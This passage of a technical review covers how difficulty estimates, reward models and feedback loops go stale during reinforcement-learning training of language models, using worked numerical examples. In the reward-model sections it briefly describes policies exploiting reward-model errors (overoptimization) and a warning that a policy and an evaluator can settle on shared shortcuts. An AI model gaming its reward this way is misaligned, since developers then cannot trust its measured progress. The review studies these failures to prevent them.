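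The static curriculum may have succeeded because it needs only the order of the problems, which changed slowly. Stale scores did little harm to the signal late in the run, when problems with a stored average success rate of 0.40 had risen to 0.56. At either rate, a group of eight attempts is almost certainly mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures. Stale scores did more harm earlier, at step 2,500, when the stored average was 0.85 and the current one was 0.94. A single problem with a success rate of 0.85 has a 0.73 chance of producing a mixed group, compared with 0.39 for a problem with a rate of 0.94.

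Fixed-medium training had fresh readings and the most informative problems, yet its best accuracy was practically the same as standard training's. It reached that accuracy after 450 to 700 updates, while standard training went through all 7,473 problems. It reduced generation by less, because the program had to sample answers to a problem before rejecting it.

Following the model's progress seemed to help more in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026). The paper trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Every 100 steps, the program tested the model on held-out puzzles at each difficulty level. It moved on to harder puzzles sooner if the model was ahead of set thresholds, and mixed in more levels if the model got worse at easy ones. Accuracy over four seeds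 averaged 42.4 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for a fixed schedule and 26.4 percent for plain GRPO.

The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one with every seed, but the margin ranged from 1.3 to 17.0 points, and plain GRPO ended at 7.7 percent in two of its four runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result doesn't contradict the one on GSM8K. Countdown's levels depend on how many numbers a puzzle contains, so the fixed schedule had no stale scores, but its pace didn't adjust to the model's progress.

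### Reusing old rollouts: DARE

Remeasuring every problem before each training step takes a lot of compute, so DARE, the method of Zhou and colleagues, reuses stored answers. It weights each answer by the current model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's probability, a ratio kept within limits. The estimated success rate is the total weight of the correct answers divided by the total weight of all the answers.

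Suppose a problem has four stored answers, two right and two wrong, for a raw success rate of 0.50. Compared with the model that wrote them, the current model is 2 and 1.5 times as likely to write the two right answers, and half as likely to write each wrong one. Weighting the answers by these ratios gives an estimated success rate of 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78.

When one or two answers have most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable. DARE therefore computes an effective sample size, which is the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 3, the lowest value DARE accepts. For lower values, DARE predicts difficulty from similar problems.

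On 200 held-out problems, DARE's average error was 0.189, compared with 0.299 for stored rates without the weights and 0.169 for fresh rates. Even a perfect estimate would show some error, because the reference rate came from only eight answers.

Reweighting cannot correct the estimate for a problem whose stored answers are all wrong. The estimated success rate is zero whatever the weights, even if the model has since learned to solve the problem. The sampling rule could make this error permanent. With the default setting, the printed formula gives no weight to a problem with an estimated rate of zero, and it gives a problem at 0.2 less than a billionth of the weight of one at 0.5. Zhou and colleagues report gains from special treatment of hard problems, however, so their program may reduce the weight of such problems less than the printed formula does.

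With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE reached 67 percent on MATH-500 in 42 steps, while random selection took 118. The effect of better difficulty estimates on final accuracy was less clear. When Zhou and colleagues tested different estimators with the same selection rule, training with DARE's estimates led to a final accuracy of 69.8 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for random selection. Asking the model to judge difficulty also led to 69.8 percent, even though its estimates were about as inaccurate as guessing 0.5 for every problem.

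The full method reached 72.6 percent, but besides changing the selection, it gives hard problems 16 rollouts, some with hints from earlier successes, and rewards short answers to easy problems.

### Sharing evidence between problems: FADE and graphs

DARE's weights need stored answers to each problem, and a problem in a large dataset may have few. With 150,000 problems and 256 per step, training returns to each problem about every 590 steps. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's skills change quickly over such a period, while the relative difficulty of two similar problems hardly changes. A single running average per problem has to track both. If it discounts old results quickly, it loses the order of the problems, and if it discounts them slowly, its success rates lag behind the model's current skills.

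FADE estimates the model's skill and each problem's difficulty separately. It represents each problem as 32 numbers computed from its text and estimates the model's current skill along each of those dimensions. It predicts the log-odds of success as the model's skill on that kind of problem minus a difficulty score for the individual problem. After each batch, it updates the skill estimates quickly and the difficulty scores of the problems in that batch slowly.

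If a model has a skill of 0.5 on two algebra problems with difficulty scores of 0.5 and 1.5, its log-odds of success are 0 and −1, so the predicted success rates are 50 and 27 percent. If its results on other algebra problems show that its skill has risen to 1.5, the predictions become 73 and 50 percent, even though the model has attempted neither problem again.

Over a full run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, FADE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with measured success rates, compared with 0.95 for fresh sampling. FADE used 0.06 GPU-hours, while fresh sampling used 42.8. When Duncun and colleagues made skills and difficulty scores change at the same speed, FADE's correlation fell to 0.74.

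They also put FADE into four existing programs that choose problems or divide rollouts among them. With the same rollout budget, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 2.9 points for the Qwen model and by 1.3 to 1.8 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One of the programs, PCL, had scored 35.0 percent on Qwen with its own estimator, below the 37.0 percent of GRPO without selection, so selecting problems using poor estimates can be worse than not selecting them at all.

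These runs lasted 450 steps and visited each problem less than once on average. I therefore suspect the gains come more from predicting success on problems the model has never tried than from correcting outdated measurements of its success rate.

In *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) link problems with similar texts and sort them into 320 groups, each with a common success rate. New results on a problem update its group's rate and can move the problem or its neighbours to another group. The method took about 0.12 GPU-hours, compared with 45 for fresh sampling before each step. On Qwen, its estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with measured success rates, compared with 0.97 for fresh sampling.

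Liu and colleagues also tested success rates measured once before training, and conclude that these quickly become outdated. On Qwen, however, the average error of these rates grew only from 0.116 early in training to 0.151 late in training. Over the whole run it was 0.135, compared with 0.183 for the graph method. The graph method was much less accurate early on, with an error of 0.290, but slightly more accurate by the middle of training (0.133 against 0.139) and clearly more accurate at the end. The one-time measurement's low overall error is consistent with the static curriculum's good results, though the measurement took about 30 GPU-hours.

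Estimators also differ in how they treat uncertainty. If a problem's success rate is known to be 0.5, a group of eight attempts has a 0.992 chance of including both successes and failures. If every success rate is equally likely, the chance is only 0.778. Sha and colleagues rank problems by this expected chance, which favours well-measured ones. But only selected problems are measured again, so an uncertain problem can keep ranking too low to be selected. FADE instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, and removing the bonus lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in both programs tested.

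### What eight answers can show

A success rate p estimated from eight answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/8), which is 0.18 at p = 0.5. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight answers will be wrong about two thirds of the time, so a program that permanently drops unsolved problems will lose many that the model could learn from.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much this noise affects difficulty labels. They labelled a problem hard if Qwen2.5-0.5B solved it at most 10 percent of the time, and compared the sets of hard problems from repeated measurements. With 8 to 16 answers per problem, the overlap between sets (the number of problems in both divided by the number in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 answers per problem.

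With 32 answers, two measurements of the same model overlapped by 0.80, and measurements of separately trained models overlapped by 0.75. Most of the apparent difference between training runs was therefore sampling noise.

Combining noisy labels can increase the error. Earlier research had defined "unlearnable" problems as those that stayed hard but were solved at least occasionally in every run. Applied to five runs, that rule left 74 problems. When Chakma and colleagues excluded a problem only if it went unsolved in all five runs, 228 remained. Of 218 problems excluded for never earning a reward, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. The model did improve on the "unlearnable" problems during training, at about a third of its rate on the learnable ones.

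Picking problems by their measured success rate also selects for noise, whether the readings picked are the most extreme, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, or in the middle. Suppose 800 easy problems have a true success rate of 0.8 and 200 medium ones have a rate of 0.5. A program samples eight answers to each problem and keeps the problems with three to five correct answers. It keeps about 142 of the medium problems, but also about 162 easy ones that happened to score low. The average measured success rate of the selected problems is 0.55. If the program measures them again, the average will rise to about 0.66 although the model has not changed, and a developer could easily mistake the rise for learning.

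*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found a similar pattern using a method that picks problems by their past results and then checks them again. Most of the problems that failed the second check were relatively easy. The researchers conclude that past results are unreliable for filtering. If the model had improved, its past results would understate its current success rate, which would explain the pattern. But selecting from a mostly easy pool would produce the same pattern even if the model had not improved.

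One remedy is to adjust each measured success rate towards the typical rate for the pool. In the example, the best estimate for a problem with four right answers out of eight is 0.62. Another remedy is to select problems with one set of answers and measure progress with a second set. This removes the selection bias from the progress measurement but doubles the sampling for those problems.

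## Reward models that lag behind the policy

A reward model can become a worse guide even though its weights never change, because the responses it scores change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of responses that the policy wrote just after supervised fine-tuning. Training then moves the policy towards responses that score well, which may look less and less like the ones people compared. This shift is auto-induced, since the policy's own updates cause it. The scores can lose validity without going stale, because scoring the same response again gives the same number. A stored success rate, by contrast, goes stale as the model gets better at the problem.

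### Measuring the drift with a simulated judge

People can't score thousands of responses after every update, so researchers often study the problem without human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in their place. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's choices, then trained the policy on the proxy's scores. They also scored the policy's responses with the gold model to see whether they were really improving.

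According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then fell. During the rise, going from 4 to 16 nats would double the gain. The proxy's score kept growing at large divergences, which widened the gap between the two scores. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the damage, and the effect of model size was regular enough to predict how high the gold score would peak. A developer who relies on real human judges sees only the proxy's curve during training and can't tell from it where the peak is.

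### Why more comparisons of old responses are not enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this failure would occur even with unlimited data from the starting policy:

1. A reward model can only approximate human judgment. No setting of its weights reproduces people's preferences exactly, so statisticians would call it misspecified.
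2. With enough comparisons, training finds the weights that fit best on the starting policy's responses.
3. Once the policy has moved, other weights usually fit its responses better.
4. The program still computes advantages from the old weights, so its updates generally point in the wrong direction, and training may never reach the best policy.

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the rule linking inputs to labels unchanged. Here the inputs are pairs of responses and the labels are people's preferences, which don't change for a given pair.

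Suppose the starting policy writes short answers two-thirds of the time and long ones otherwise, while the current policy does the reverse (all numbers are invented). People have compared 900 pairs of answers from the starting policy. On average, 400 pairs contain two short answers, 100 contain two long ones, and 400 are mixed, which we can ignore. In each unmixed pair, one answer includes a worked example. People prefer that answer in 80 percent of the short pairs but only 30 percent of the long ones, where the example makes a long answer tedious. The reward model is too simple to account for length, so it can learn only one number, the share of pairs in which the answer with an example wins.

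| | Short pairs | Long pairs | Share won by the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the starting policy | 400 | 100 | 70% |
| Same number from the current policy | 100 | 400 | 40% |
| Weight for each old comparison | 1/4 | 4 | |
| Old comparisons after weighting | 100 | 400 | 40% |

The frozen reward model always gives the higher score to the answer with an example. Its ranking matches people's on 70 percent of the old pairs but only 40 percent of the new ones, and training on its scores leads the policy to add examples to long answers.

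Importance weighting corrects this without new labels. The current policy is half as likely as the old one to write any given short answer, so a pair of short answers gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. It is twice as likely to write any given long answer, so a pair of long answers gets a weight of 4. The reward model then learns from the old comparisons as if they came in the proportions the current policy would produce. The human judgments need no correction, because people would choose the same answer whichever policy wrote the pair.

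A reward model that could account for length would have learned both numbers, 80 and 30 percent, from the original data. The change in proportions would then do no lasting harm, although the reward model would still have only 100 long pairs to learn from.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. By the measure DARE uses for stored answers, the 500 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 154 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 4 requires about 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Real weights can be far larger because they multiply over every token. If each token in two 50-token responses is 10 percent more likely under the current policy, the pair's weight is about 13,800.

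To control this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. The reward models therefore trained on almost equally weighted data. The method still worked well. For a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote summaries, the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to reference ones rose from 62.9 to 73.6 percent over three seeds. But the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time it retrains the reward model. A test with one seed separated some of the ingredients:

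| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard, with the PPO algorithm | 59.6% |
| With a new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The new KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The rest may come from retraining itself, since a new reward model may make different mistakes from the ones the policy has learned to exploit. A run that retrained with equal weights would settle the question, but the ablations don't include one. In another test, an exponent of 0.03 gave a slightly lower win rate than 0.001, so there is no sign that stronger weighting helped.

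Better evidence for the weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model. Training with the full weights came close to the best policy in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

Another way to avoid new labels is to train the reward model so that its internal representations of old and new text are similar. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, used this method to transfer from English to three other languages, and average accuracy rose from 0.621 to 0.661. However, they tested fixed changes of domain, not a policy that keeps changing.

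### New comparisons in every round

Developers can instead collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process:

1. The latest policy, a model with 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chooses between them.
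3. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main tests, starts from the same checkpoint as in earlier rounds and learns from the choices.
4. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 6,000 steps.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances if the policy had restarted from the fine-tuned model each time. The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again when the policy was far from its starting point, which the average scores partly hid. Differences among the highest scores matter most, because training moves the policy towards high-scoring outputs.

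Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the benefit probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round there were 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But training on only the newest 1,000 also clearly beat the first round, which suggests that fresh comparisons help even without more data. Pooling the comparisons may also help when the policy restarts, because the policy then passes again through the region that the older ones cover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, at least with the smaller reward models.

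Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newer reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy over the long training. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but it did not match the results of restarting and could not rescue the worst runs.

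Restarting throws away the previous round's policy training and may limit how far the policy can improve. The right number of rounds could also differ in other settings, because these models are very small and the gold model gives consistent scores, whereas people often disagree.

### Fresh labels can still ruin a reward model

A program can also update the reward model after every batch, so that it never falls a whole round behind the policy. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this using a language model, IPVRM, as the reward model to score unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. The score depends on how much more probable the tokens so far are under IPVRM than under a reference model, averaged over those tokens. A checker marks each finished solution right or wrong, and training raises the score at every position in correct solutions and lowers it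 at every position in incorrect ones.

This kind of reward model needs updating even if it starts out perfect. If the policy at first completes a half-finished solution correctly 30 percent of the time, and later 60 percent, the correct value for that text doubles. The correct values change as well as the mix of responses.

On Llama-3.2-1B, simple updates on new rollouts quickly drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance, even though the checker supplied fresh labels throughout. The policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute this to imbalance, because the policy gets most easy problems right and most hard ones wrong.

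Suppose seven of eight solutions to a problem are right. The reward model converts each solution's score to a probability of success, and each solution pushes the score up or down by the error in that probability. If the scores are all zero, each probability is 0.5, so the seven right solutions push up by 0.5 each and the wrong one pushes down by 0.5, for a net push of +3. This raises the scores of all the solutions, so the reward model can reduce its loss by learning that the problem is easy, which doesn't help it tell right solutions from wrong ones.

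Two rules restore the balance (leaving out a safety margin that the method also uses):

- Adjust for difficulty. The program adds the log-odds of success on the problem, here ln 7 or 1.95, to the score before converting it. A score of zero now means a probability of 0.875. The right solutions push up by 0.125 each and the wrong one pushes down by 0.875, so the pushes cancel. The score then only has to show how a solution differs from the average for its problem.
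- Give more weight to the rare result. Each right solution gets a weight equal to the failure rate, 1/8, and each wrong one a weight equal to the success rate, 7/8. Both sides then have a total weight of 7/8. If all the solutions have the same result, their weight is zero.

With both rules, a score of zero gives a total upward push of 0.11 and a downward push of 0.77, so the one wrong solution dominates. This does more than balance the two pushes, but it fits the stated aim of learning most from failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones.

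In the Llama experiment, either rule prevented the collapse, and using both worked best. The evidence for the collapse comes from this one small model. With Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 16.7 percent with balancing and 15.4 percent without it. The unbalanced version still beat GRPO with the checker alone, which scored 14.5 percent, but the two runs also used different policy update rules.

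The timing of updates can also matter. Ackermann and colleagues got better results from retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples than every 25,000 or 50,000. Each update reset the network that predicts the policy's expected reward, and they suspect frequent updates left it too little time to become accurate. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training the model that writes its grading criteria, and uses the rewards to decide when to switch. Switching at fixed or random times instead lowered the scores of both models.

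### Updating without asking people again

IPVRM can easily get new labels because a program checks the answers, but tasks that depend on human judgment need another source of labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to act as a judge that compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the judge can be right for bad reasons, so training also rewards critiques that make the same main points as a human critique.

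Few datasets include human critiques, so a second reward model, MetaRM, predicts the reward for examples without one. At each step, the program first updates MetaRM on the judge's latest critiques of examples that have a human critique, then uses it to score the rest. MetaRM's accuracy stayed high with these updates. A frozen copy started out about as accurate but gradually got worse.

People wrote the critiques only once, but an outside language model can keep producing new labels by comparing them with what the judge currently writes. The chosen version of this comparison was right on 86 percent of 49 hand-labelled examples. The extra work increased the time per training step by 26 percent for a 7-billion-parameter judge (from 156 to 196 seconds) and by 17 percent for a 32-billion-parameter judge (from 655 to 766 seconds).

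Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next-token probabilities, into the reward model. After each policy update, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model on these pairs. It treats the reward model's own ranking as the correct label, so it needs no new outside labels. The training updates only the final scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states, which keeps the computation low.

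The table compares versions of the method that train the policy with the RLOO algorithm. It gives win rates for LLaMA3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, and for a smaller model on summarization.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels, no hidden states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 27.4% | 50.6% |
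| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling can make a reward model's errors worse. If the model gives the worse of two responses a score of 1.2 and the better one 0.8, the update will widen that gap, much as a majority vote can reinforce a wrong answer. The second row is consistent with this danger, since updating on self-made labels hurt summarization badly. R2M did much better with the same kind of labels, so the hidden states probably add useful information. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 26.4 percent.

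R2M also raised the LLaMA reward model's accuracy on a fixed preference test from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. But a fixed test does not measure how well the reward model judges the policy's latest responses, which is where drift would appear. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) likewise updates a reward model on the policy's own responses by self-supervision. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts. External judges supplied R2M's win rates, which is some reassurance for runs as long as those tested.

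### Online RLHF and its collapse

The most direct comparison of update schedules comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated people's choices. They tested three basic schedules:

- Offline: the starting policy writes all the responses for comparison. The program trains the reward model on the choices, then trains the policy.
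- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, the program trains both models again from their initial weights, using all the choices so far. The new policy writes the next responses for comparison.
- Online: the program makes small updates to both models after every 64 choices and never restarts them.

Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training with the same number of choices. The best version combined online training with 100 small scoring networks attached to the reward model, and collected choices between the two responses on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000. The paper's claim of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation.

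Online training worked this well only after a small change to the policy's update. Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both gave worse results than the changed update.

In the original update, a response's signal is the predicted chance that people prefer it to the other response, minus one half. If that chance is 0.7 for one response, it gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2, because the program uses each pair in both orders. The change adds a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. They no longer cancel, so each update slightly favours the kind of response the policy already writes.

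Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge prevents the collapse. Reward-model drift is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the reward model was learning from fresh choices all along and the nudge changes only the policy's update. The sampling method may be another cause. The policy wrote its responses using only the five most probable tokens at each position, while the update applied to the full distribution. Wang, Steeves and Liu found that such a mismatch can raise entropy until performance fails, even when the net advantage is zero, and that a positive net advantage lowers entropy. The nudge makes the net signal positive, so it would counteract this rise. Comparing entropy in runs with and without the nudge would test this explanation, but Asghari and colleagues report no such comparison.

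A positive shift in rewards doesn't stabilize every kind of training. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles with a mismatch between the sampler and the learner. When the model learned from stored responses, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, which never push a response's probability down. But those rewards made training the least stable of the three kinds tested when the model learned from its own new responses.

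### Choosing how often to update

| Reward model | Extra computation | New labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | None | The policy exploits errors that nobody corrects |
| Retrained on reweighted old labels | A few more training runs | None | Too few old comparisons resemble current responses |
| Retrained periodically on new labels | Repeated training of the reward model, and of the policy if it restarts | A batch in each round | Errors grow within each round |
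| Updated continuously with outside labels | 17 to 26 percent more time per step with MetaRM | At every step | Unbalanced batches or unstable policy updates cause a collapse |
| Updated continuously with its own labels | Small with R2M | None | The reward model reinforces its own mistakes |

A frozen reward model is reasonable for a short run with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the version whose responses people compared. For longer runs that depend on human judgment, periodically retraining the reward model has the strongest support. Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. both found that it beats a single round, and both restarted the policy from its initial weights and pooled the comparisons from all rounds. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, which grows with the number of rounds.

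Continuous updating makes more sense when new labels are easy to get, as with a checker, or when human labels are so expensive that needing fewer of them justifies the extra engineering. It also needs more supervision, since the updates caused the failures in the IPVRM and online RLHF experiments. Relying on the reward model's own labels is the riskiest option, and the good results for R2M are not yet enough to recommend it for long runs.

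Under any of these schedules, a developer needs outside comparisons of the current policy's responses that are not used in training. Fifty new comparisons, which give a standard error of about 7 points, would be enough to detect a drop in agreement as large as the one in the worked example.

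## When a feedback loop settles

When a policy is trained on its own rollouts, or a reward model on comparisons of those rollouts, each model influences the data used to train the next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a theory of when such a cycle settles. It concerns predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the bank then trains its next model on the result.

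### Stable points and optimal points

A stable point is a model that retraining would leave unchanged, because no other model has a lower loss on the data the stable model brings about. An optimal point is a model with the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it would bring about.

A coin example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ. A model with a single weight w predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + w. The prediction affects the coin, which lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2w. If w starts at 0, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, so retraining sets w to 0.2. That raises the probability to 0.74, so the next retraining sets w to 0.24, and w eventually settles at 0.25.

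| | w | Prediction | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point | 0.33 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is overconfident by almost 7 points, but its error is lower because its predictions make the coin more predictable. Retraining would change this model because its prediction is too high for its own data.

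Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to the current data, while steering changes the data to make them easier to predict. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. A developer can check for stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether the loss falls. Checking for optimality is harder because data collected under one model don't generally show how well another would perform once deployed.

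### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the sensitivity is smaller than the curvature divided by the smoothness constant. Each term measures one link in the loop:

- Sensitivity is the most that the data can move when the model's weights move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that examples would have to travel to turn one set into the other.
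- The smoothness constant is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when an example moves by one unit.
- Curvature is how steeply the loss bends upward around its minimum, at the least. With high curvature, a small shift of the weights is enough to cancel a change in the gradient.

If two models are one unit apart, their data differ by at most the sensitivity. Their gradients then differ by at most sensitivity × smoothness, and the retrained models by at most sensitivity × smoothness / curvature. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together. In the coin example, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the smoothness and curvature are both 2 (counting only changes in the outcome), so the ratio is 0.2 and the distance from the stable point falls from 0.25 to 0.05 to 0.01.

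Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is 0.5 or less and 0 when it is higher. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable point exists because the data change abruptly at the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a loss with no curvature for which retraining alternates between two extremes, however weak the model's influence on the data is.

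The condition also limits how far apart stable and optimal points can be. If the loss changes at a bounded rate as examples change, the distance is at most twice that bound times the sensitivity, divided by the curvature. So when a model only weakly influences its data, a stable model is nearly optimal.

### A recursion with an outside signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. One of his examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, since the platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times. The derivation is short:

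1. The average outcome is a·s + b·f. Here s is a fixed outside signal, such as quality, and f is the current prediction. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the signal and the feedback.
2. Training chooses the next prediction p to minimize (p − m)² + d·p², where m is that average outcome. The second term is regularization, a penalty of strength d on large predictions.
3. At the minimum, 2(p − m) + 2dp = 0, so p = m/(1 + d).
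4. The next prediction is therefore (a·s + b·f)/(1 + d).

Setting the next prediction equal to f gives the stable point, a·s/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + d), so the loop settles when b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. With s = 1, a = 1 and a first prediction of 0:

| Round | b = 0.5, d = 0 | b = 1.5, d = 0 | b = 1.5, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
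| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

In the last column, the error shrinks to 0.75 times its previous value each round. Regularization keeps the feedback from diverging here, though its usual purpose is to prevent overfitting.

A loop can settle on a badly calibrated model. Both loops that settle end at a prediction of 2, but only one prediction is accurate. With b = 0.5, the outcome at the stable point is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as predicted. With b = 1.5 and d = 1, the outcome is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, twice the prediction, and only the penalty keeps the prediction from rising.

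Hardt claims that regularized retraining recovers the outside signal up to a scaling factor, so it ranks videos by quality. This ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and no feedback, and another has a quality of 0.6 and feedback of strength b = 0.5. Without regularization, their predictions settle at 1 and 1.2, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt gives the formula for unequal feedback and notes that the stable point need not be proportional to the signal.

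The recursion also gives a way to measure the feedback. In the last column of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.375. The ratio of these changes is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + d gives b = 1.5. Two rounds of retraining are enough if the data are plentiful and the signal and feedback stay constant between rounds. If either changes, the ratio no longer isolates b.

### With no outside signal

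If a is zero, the next prediction is b/(1 + d) times the current one. Without regularization, a starting value of 4 shrinks to 2 and then 1 when b = 0.5, and grows to 6 and then 9 when b = 1.5. A starting value of −4 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. When b = 1, every starting value is a stable point. As long as the feedback is positive, retraining can change the size of the prediction but can't correct a wrong sign.

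Hardt's theorems assume a nonzero signal, so applying this case to intrinsic rewards is an interpretation. Let the prediction stand for how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. If b is above 1 + d, training strengthens whichever preference the model started with, in line with the sharpening theorem for majority votes. The comparison leaves out several things:

- The starting model contains outside information from pretraining, which is why amplifying its preferences can raise accuracy at first.
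- Problems share weights, so training on some can reverse the model's preference on another. The one-number recursion with positive feedback rules out such reversals.
- A KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model, not towards zero.

If the penalty is d·(p − r)², where r is the reference model's preference, the next preference becomes (b·f + d·r)/(1 + d). With b = 1.5 and d = 1, the loop settles at 2r. The reference model now acts as the outside signal, so the result no longer depends on where the loop started, but it doubles any error in the reference model's preference.

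### Strong influence and mixtures of models

Two papers from 2026 prove a kind of stability without assuming a limit on the model's influence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers algorithms with low regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, both measured on the data that actually arrived. The paper proves that picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives a mixture that is stable to within the average regret per round.

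The proof first shows that each model's loss on the example it received differs from its expected loss only by chance, and that these differences average out to zero. The remaining term is the regret, which the algorithm keeps low whatever data arrive, even if its own models caused them.

Keeping old data is enough to make the threshold example settle. If each model trains on all outcomes so far instead of only the latest, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. About half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best single prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The error from training on all outcomes approaches the same value, while retraining on only the latest outcome gives an error of 1 in every round.

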